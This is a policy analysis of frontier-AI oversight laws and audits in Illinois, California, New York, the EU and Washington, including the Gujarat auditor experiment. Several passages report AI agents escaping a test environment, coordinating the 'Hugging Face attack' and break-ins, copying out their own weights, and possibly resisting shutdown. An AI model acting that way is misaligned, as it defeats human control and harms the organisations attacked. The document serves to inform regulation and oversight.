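Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that the House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators had amended the bill in response to concerns from Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI Project and others. The amendments clarified who could act as an auditor and how to protect company secrets. Legislators also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028.

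The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's SB 53. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and it also has each company write its own framework. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq (2026), the law applies to any developer whose models people in Illinois can use, even if the developer is based elsewhere.

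A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company has published a framework and followed it, issued its transparency reports, and avoided misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not have to cover the law's separate duties to report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. An auditor might still find an unreported incident, because the framework has to explain how the company identifies and responds to such incidents.

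The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The ban on financial interests would clearly exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer. The law doesn't define a financial interest, so it's less clear whether the ban would exclude Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, whose parent company runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

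The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes under the law. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The law does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model, so a company could dispute whether it has to allow either.

In the report, the auditor states whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations and the reasons for them. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The auditor discloses the methods used and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the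 attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

The company decides what to redact. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions where it safely can. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the law lets the company keep its redactions. If the evidence of a violation is in a redacted passage, a prosecutor might have to sue to see it.

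Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Skipping the audit and breaking the framework are both violations, and the attorney general can use the published audit report to find breaches. In the deterrence condition, the audit raises p, the chance that someone catches and punishes a breach, but doesn't change F, the penalty, which is small. Suppose that breaking a framework saves a company $20 million and that audits lead to a fine for every breach. Even at the maximum, the fines would exceed the saving only if a court counted at least eight violations, one at $1 million and seven at $3 million.

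The published report probably matters more than the fines. A signed finding that a company skipped a safety test would be hard to dismiss as a critic's opinion, and customers and insurers could act on it without waiting for a court.

Illinois also tightened the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. A company must report within 72 hours of learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred, which is less open to dispute than California's undefined "discover". But Illinois copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word, so the Hugging Face attack probably would not have qualified there either.

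Other duties start earlier. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the law's general effective date as January 1, 2027. From then on, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a statement naming its main owners and contacts and paid a share of the cost of administering the law. The company doesn't have to pass a safety test to file, so the requirement only loosely resembles a license. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

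Illinois lets a developer follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state law, but only if the federal rule also requires similar independent audits.

Passing every audit does not guarantee that a company's models are safe. Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company might follow its framework completely and have a model that is "still a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law a huge step forward. As a next step, he wants outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release.

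### Voluntary verifiers in California, prosecutors in New York

California's two new laws deal with the quality of auditors. SB 813, written by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems and models for safety. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed both by mid-September 2026.

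Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out. A California State Senate press release calls SB 813's framework "voluntary" and gives January 1 as its start date. The state's Government Operations Agency will run it.

According to the California Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft of SB 813 would have created a commission to write two sets of standards. Minimum standards would have been used to check whether a system met California's legal requirements, and advanced standards would have applied to systems that went well beyond them. Only selected auditors would have qualified as verification organizations able to certify that a system met the advanced standards. This would have addressed Wisor's concern, because a verifier could have judged a system against the commission's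 standards rather than the company's own plan.

Companies might volunteer for verification to win over customers or insurers. But a company that expects to fail a strict verification won't volunteer, so the state may learn most about the developers that least need checking.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and report safety incidents promptly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes. Her office announced maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators had passed set the maximum for a first violation at $10 million.

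Reports conflict on whether New York requires an audit. Dougherty writes that a developer needs a single audit when it becomes large enough for the law to apply. But Latham & Watkins and the analysis on Mondaq, which compare the states' statutes in more detail, both find no audit requirement in the law.

On November 17, 2026, the day after California sued OpenAI, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. The unit will also develop policy proposals and lend technical experts to other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). James's office already enforces laws against deceptive business practices and hacking, so the unit could help with a case like California's. The office has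 also encouraged AI employees to report wrongdoing.

An auditor visits every company each year, while prosecutors usually need a tip or a public incident before they investigate. But James's staff, unlike auditors, don't depend on AI companies for their next contract.

### The company hires its own inspector

In Illinois, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims still depend "entirely" on companies' own tests or on assessors that companies pick. This slightly exaggerates, since METR tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, though such tests can't reveal what happened inside the company.

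Even evaluators with a strong reputation for independence feel this pressure. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. If METR still feels the pressure, banning fees would not remove it, because evaluators also need companies to give them access.

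A simple condition, similar to the one for companies, describes the auditor's position. An auditor who cares only about money reports a serious breach when

k > q × v

Here v is what the auditor expects to earn from keeping the client, q is how much a critical report raises the chance of losing that client, and k is the expected cost to the auditor of hiding the breach. Suppose the client is worth $3 million in future profit and a critical report makes losing it 40 percentage points more likely. Reporting the breach then costs the auditor $1.2 million in expected profit. If there is only a 5 percent chance that anyone will discover a cover-up, discovery would have to cost the auditor more than $24 million for reporting to be the more profitable choice.

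Illinois's ban on payments tied to results doesn't change q, because the company can still hire a different auditor when the contract ends. Competition among auditors can make this worse. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commercial auditor argues that the outside audits in September's White House accord need rules, partly to keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

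### What happened when Gujarat assigned the auditors

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives the best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing their auditors. Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private auditor that the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

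The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in the new system. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers visited some plants soon after the audit to repeat the auditor's measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, which gave the researchers a fair comparison.

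Under the old system, auditors greatly underreported pollution. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from a smokestack. When the researchers measured the emissions themselves, they found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they were choosing numbers that let the plants pass.

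Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the plants they had been assigned than on the ones that had hired them, so the dishonesty came largely from the incentives. The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical variation among plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. In 2015, Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random.

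In the auditor's condition, random assignment and the central fund brought q close to zero, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for a bad report. The repeat measurements and the bonus for accuracy raised k. The trial made all these changes together, so we can't tell from it whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements. A state that copied only the cheapest part might see a much smaller effect.

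The result applies best to AI when auditors are checking simple facts. For example, a second auditor could check the same logs to see whether a company ran its cyberattack test on the version it released. But nobody can remeasure a company's catastrophic risk the way an engineer can remeasure smoke. If two auditors disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, a regulator may not be able to tell which one is being lenient.

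Random assignment would also be less unpredictable than in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants. Only a handful of companies are large enough to be covered by the Illinois law, and with so few developers and auditors, an auditor would soon be assigned the same company again. Under any assignment system, audit staff who hoped to work for a developer one day would have a reason to be lenient.

An honest report also has to have consequences. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, and it concentrated its harshest penalties on extreme polluters, which may be why those plants cleaned up most. Under the Illinois law, an honest report of a serious breach might lead to a $1 million fine. Assigned auditors could therefore improve the public's information about AI companies much more than they improve the companies' behavior.

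Illinois will collect fees from large developers to cover the cost of administering its law. It could create a central fund by collecting the auditors' fees the same way and choosing the auditors itself, but the legislature would have to change the law first.

### Scarce auditors, trade secrets and unsettled standards

Wiblin, who supports much stronger oversight, concedes that there are too few qualified evaluators to audit every leading developer in depth. Few firms will qualify if Illinois interprets its rule on expertise strictly, but a loose interpretation may let large consulting firms hire one or two specialists and sell a superficial check. The delay until 2028 gives new firms time to train staff, though few will invest in training before they know what an audit has to include.

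Companies also worry that auditors, like embedded evaluators, could carry trade secrets to rivals. Illinois's limits on copying and note-taking reduce this risk, but they also make the auditor's work harder to check. In Gujarat, the repeat measurements helped keep auditors honest, but an AI auditor who can't keep notes or copies has little to show a second auditor. A secure archive at the company would let state officials review the audit while still protecting trade secrets.

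The lack of an accepted standard is harder to solve. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there is no generally accepted way to audit a frontier developer. TechNet, an association of technology executives, complained to Illinois legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

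This objection is weaker for the audit Illinois requires, because the company sets the standard when it writes its framework. Checking whether a company ran a test it promised to run every six months takes little subjective judgment. But if a framework says only that the company "may consider" a precaution, an auditor has to invent a meaning or accept almost anything the company did. TechNet's complaint is therefore partly about vague promises, which the companies could fix by writing them more precisely.

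If the state wrote the standard instead, it could get it wrong. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. For example, an auditor may learn little from a required test of biological knowledge once every new model passes it. But if legislators wait for the science to settle, companies will keep setting their own standards.

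### California's plan to set the standard

On September 18, 2026, after the summer's AI attacks, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend within two months how to require companies to have their frameworks independently checked and to host outside evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. He also asked for plans for emergency shutdowns and for reporting more kinds of incidents in which developers lose control of their models, and told the agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

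Newsom released the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. Licensed verification organizations would turn the state's minimum standards into tests, monitor the companies continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Illinois officials have no right to see the full text of an audit.

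The state could revoke the license of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. This raises k in the auditor's condition, because a lenient verifier would risk losing every client at once. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign verifiers to companies, as in Gujarat. It proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, so it seems to assume that companies will keep paying auditors even if they no longer choose them.

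Companies would have to prove that they were complying, which reverses the usual burden of proof. Wiblin explains that if a company couldn't, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did. He adds that companies would have to report any loss of control, even if it hurt nobody. The deadline for reporting a critical safety incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack and probably about many of the other escapes that California alleges.

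Companies would also report every quarter how much of their computing power they use for automated AI research, and the state could cap that amount. Wiblin warns that legislators would have to define AI research carefully, or companies could relabel it as other work. A model that writes code for a customer's product and a model that improves the company's training software may be doing very similar work.

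The most disputed power would let officials order a company to shut down a model. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model, and they could act only if the company was unable or unwilling to contain the danger. The order would take effect immediately, but the company could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and withdraw the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

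These limits would make a shutdown more predictable than the federal order that took Fable 5 offline in June, which cited no published standard. An order might still come too late, or fail if copies of the model were running elsewhere. Companies would therefore have to test their shutdown plans against possible failures, such as the model resisting or copying itself to another system.

Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation. But the recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts, and companies may then challenge the law. Wiblin expects them to argue that it violates free speech, regulates conduct outside California, or allows shutdowns without due process. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report but did not mention the cap on automated research.

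On November 23, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators don't return until December 7. If they pass a law in 2027 by the ordinary route, it won't take effect until January 2028, the month Illinois's audit requirement begins. They could make it effective at once with a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, but almost all of them would need to agree on the details. The governor could also call a special session, where a law passed by a simple majority would take effect about three months after the session ended.

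## The European Union: a voluntary code backed by fines

The European Union already has several of the powers that Newsom's report recommends for California. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand internal documents from frontier developers, test their models, tell them to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine them. These powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many uses of AI. The Act combines binding duties for frontier developers with a code of practice that they can choose to sign.

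### What the AI Act requires

The Act sets two levels of duty for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* lists the basic duties. A developer must document how it trained and tested the model, tell companies that build on it what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source license is exempt from the first two duties.

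Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, even if they release the models openly. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk, in essence, as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a large scale. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

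The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. *Article 51* also lets the European Commission add a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This power partly addresses Newsom's objection to the size threshold in SB 1047.

These duties take up only a few lines of the Act, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" doesn't specify which tests an engineer should run. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. A company must meet the duties, but it can choose either to sign and follow the Code or to decline and show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

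The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. These include Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose late safety report led to the protest at Google DeepMind.

### From framework to incident report

The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. It contains ten commitments (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Suppose a company that has signed the Code is training a model that may turn out to be good at cyberattacks.

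The company must first approve a safety framework, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework sets measurable tiers of risk, describes the safeguards for each tier, and estimates when the company's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The company sends an unredacted copy within five business days to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. After a release, the company reviews the framework at least once a year and records any failures to follow it.

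Next, the company identifies the model's risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, partly through open-ended testing meant to reveal unexpected behavior. That requirement goes beyond most companies' own frameworks, which scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, according to Stelling and colleagues.

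The company then runs evaluations that are at least state of the art, models how an attack could unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can give these estimates in words, such as "moderate", instead of numbers. It compares the result with its tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.

Before release, the company explains its conclusion in a report to the AI Office. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see what the model did. It must also state what would invalidate the company's argument that the model is safe. The company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

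Outside evaluators normally test the model before release too. The company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against those who follow the rules for testing, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI and Anthropic had both accepted this limit when, according to Reuters, they were seeking strict control over what their embedded evaluators could publish.

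If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the model contributed to | Days to report after the company learns of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights | 5 |
| A death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 |

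The second row appears to cover the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI did not have to report under SB 53. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic both told them about their incidents before these became public. The officials did not say whether those briefings were formal incident reports or met the five-day deadline.

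Outsiders see much less than the AI Office does. A company has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. SB 53 makes frameworks public, which allowed The Midas Project to compare OpenAI's conduct with the company's own rules. Under the Code, advocates depend much more on officials to notice a breach.

### The decision to go ahead

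The clearest example of what the Code adds to a company's own framework is its rule on whether to proceed with a risky model. The first column draws on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied.

| | Typical company framework | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| If the risk is too high | The company "may consider" a pause | The company "will only proceed" if it finds the risk acceptable |
| Who decides | Often unclear | The company explains to the AI Office how it made the decision |
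| If the company changes the rule | Some have weakened commitments without a clear reason | The company records what changed and why, and sends the new version to the AI Office |

If a signatory's model fails a cyberattack test, the company has to add safeguards and reassess the risk, restrict the model, or keep it off the market.

The company still defines "acceptable" and could set a generous limit, but it must now justify that limit to officials who can challenge it. The Code also expects the executive who monitors risk to have no responsibility for research or products, so the person responsible for a launch isn't the only one judging its safety. A company can divide these roles differently if it can show that its arrangement works.

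Anthropic is in an awkward position because the Code it signed, unlike its own policy of February 2026, makes no exception for when rivals are careless. Anthropic could argue that a risk is acceptable if stopping would leave the world no safer, but it would have to persuade the AI Office. So something like the promise that four leading companies made at Seoul, and later weakened, survives in Europe, where a regulator interprets it.

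### What changed between the drafts

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society groups and elsewhere. Participants could comment on the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until January 15, 2025. In March, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) announced a final round of feedback that included special workshops for the developers. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained that such workshops gave the largest companies privileged access.

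Companies argued that the drafts went beyond the Act, especially on copyright and compulsory outside testing. The Trump administration also objected in an April letter from the US mission to the EU. Civil society groups wanted strong outside testing, whistleblower protection, and a duty to assess catastrophic risks as well as threats to fundamental rights.

Neither side got everything it wanted. Earlier drafts required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the March draft made this optional. The final Code does not restore that requirement, but it makes companies consider whether threats to fundamental rights are systemic. It keeps outside testing, with the exceptions described above. Its protection for whistleblowers is weaker than in the March draft, which had a separate commitment not to retaliate against them. The final text mentions non-retaliation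 only as one example of a "healthy risk culture", though an EU directive on whistleblowers still applies.

The drafters had reason to compromise, because a voluntary code that no leading developer signed would have been of little use. But they were asking for little that was new. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the March draft's safety measures with companies' own documents. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages in documents from at least five companies.

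### Who signed

The Commission published the final Code on July 10, 2025, more than two months late. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. No leading Chinese developer is on the list.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that the rest of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It must still meet the Act's duties on copyright and transparency, but has to prove its compliance another way. The company with one of the worst grades for safety in the Future of Life Institute's index thus accepted the stricter chapter and rejected the other two. A signature is evidently not a sign of good practice.

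Meta refused to sign at all. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back frontier AI in Europe. The uncertainty is partly a matter of choice, since a company that doesn't sign has to work out for itself what will satisfy the Commission. The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act is stronger, because the Act never mentions five random samples or a 30-day limit on delaying evaluators' findings. Still, somebody had to turn the Act's general duties into specific tasks.

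The Commission replied that companies that did not sign the Code might face closer scrutiny. It also offers signatories a simpler way to show compliance, and the Act requires it to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. But signing is not conclusive evidence that a company has obeyed the law.

The Code may already be influencing documents that companies use outside Europe. Soon after the Code was published, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested that it could shape global expectations. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the basis of The Midas Project's second complaint in California, covers the same four risks as the Code and uses numbered levels that resemble the Code's tiers.

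### What the Commission can do to a company

The Commission usually starts by asking for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a bad answer. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 93* then lets the Commission ask the company to fix the problem, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it. The AI Office can also negotiate with the company, and the Commission can legally bind the company to any promises it offers.

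The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in turnover could owe up to $600 million, which is 600 times SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with €50 million in turnover, it would be 30 percent of a year's turnover.

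The European Commission's *Article 101* also allows fines for refusing access to a model, ignoring a requested measure, or giving incomplete or misleading information. The last of these would be useful against a company that answers questions with blog posts, as California says OpenAI did. But the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must let it respond before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

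In the deterrence condition, F is therefore large enough to matter even to the biggest developers. Nobody knows yet how large p is.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, 2026, less than four weeks after its powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to an undisclosed number of companies, including some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks on compliance.

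News reports conflated the safety inquiry with the copyright inquiry. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), for example, presented requests to more than 30 companies as a response to the summer's AI attacks. If Mondaq is right, most of those companies received questions about copyright and training data, and the safety inquiry was probably much smaller.

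In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether their agents' break-ins had affected organizations in the EU. Both companies had replied by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. The Commission is not known to have fined any developer under these rules or ordered one to restrict a model.

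### Whether the Act covers a failed test

The Act may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the agents escaped during a test. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers dispute that it applies. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from "the development" of a model, which suggests that the duty begins before release. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

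In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official took a middle position, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing but that the Act would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official said this had happened at Hugging Face. This approach would let the Commission act after an escape, but it would do little to help officials inspect a weak test environment beforehand. Bloomberg's sources describe a broader theory, that the company failed by assessing risk poorly during its own research.

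The companies could also point out that the attack took place in July, before the Commission's power to fine them began. Their duties already applied by then, so the Commission can argue that it is enforcing an existing rule. It would have a stronger case if it found that a company had given misleading answers in the autumn, when the Commission's powers were plainly in force.

### Late standards and the Omnibus

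The Code may eventually be replaced by a harmonized standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonized standard gets a "presumption of conformity": authorities assume it has met the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Signing the Code does not give a company this presumption. No harmonized standard is known to exist for frontier models, so the Code remains the main guide.

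The standards furthest along cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or run medical devices. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. National delegations have to reach consensus on each text, and ordinary product standards give little guidance on subjects such as discrimination. Companies complained that they would have to obey the rules before the standards explaining how to comply were ready.

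In July 2025, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, took effect in July 2026. It delayed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for those built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Starting December 2, 2026, the law also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the subject's consent.

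The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for frontier models or the date when the Commission could enforce them. One reason may be that the Code already gave frontier developers the guidance that makers of high-risk systems lacked. Advocates who want a deadline to hold have good reason to get the technical guidance finished first.

### Objections and the Commission's answers

Developers object to the cost of repeating evaluations, writing long reports and giving outsiders access. The Commission replies that following the Code costs less than proving compliance some other way. Smaller companies can file shorter reports, and all signatories can reuse information they have already given the AI Office. For the largest developers, the delay if a model fails an assessment is probably a bigger burden than these expenses, and the Code imposes that delay deliberately.

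The criticism that the Code is vague is harder to dismiss. The Code repeatedly asks for "appropriate" measures, which it defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This leaves mostly unclear how much a developer must do, so developers can't be sure they comply and the Commission may struggle to prove a violation. The AI Office chairs a group of signatories that tries to agree on how to apply the Code. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also pointed to guidance on how companies should evaluate their models and how long that should take, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

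Critics also doubt that the AI Office has enough people to supervise companies with far more engineers and computing power. It had about 125 staff in 2025, and only some of them worked on frontier models. Virkkunen says that the EU has the tools it needs, and the Commission can call on a scientific panel of 60 experts. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. Until those are ready, it will depend heavily on what companies tell it.

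Pressure from Washington could matter more than any of this. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU would fully enforce the Act and that it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission has resisted such pressure before. In July 2026, it fined Google a total of €890 million under a separate law on digital markets, and by mid-September Google had changed how it displays search results.

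## Washington: a voluntary accord and competing bills in Congress

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. The legislators behind the three state laws on frontier AI decided they couldn't wait for one, and on September 4, 2026, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". Their letter, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), asks all frontier developers to negotiate a slowdown together and let outsiders verify that each company keeps to it. The slowdown would last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

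According to the California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the three lawmakers had just read new reports on how OpenAI's agents coordinated the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI had just unveiled GPT-6 Astra. The lawmakers still wanted laws, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Two competing companies need a joint rule with an inspector if neither will pause alone. But the letter proposes no penalty and doesn't specify how anyone would know that safety had pulled ahead.

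The companies also had a legal reason to hesitate. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see a pacing pact that way. An existing federal law on joint research offers only partial protection. The firm therefore thinks companies should involve the government, and that Congress may need to create an exemption. State legislators can't grant that exemption by letter, and no company appears to have set up the framework they asked for.

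### The White House Accord

The federal government had been asking for voluntary cooperation too. In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for officials to examine frontier models before release, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reported. On September 29, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence."

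The six companies that signed were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The one-page Accord commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. It set no dates, but officials and the companies agreed on some at a December 3 meeting, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

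| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
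| Outside auditor or evaluator | Work with one to assess whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive the team's and the auditor's reports, and make sure the company fixes what they find | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance |

The outside auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company could pass with weak controls as long as they work as intended. The Accord names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, but the signers promised to meet regularly and develop shared standards. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency.

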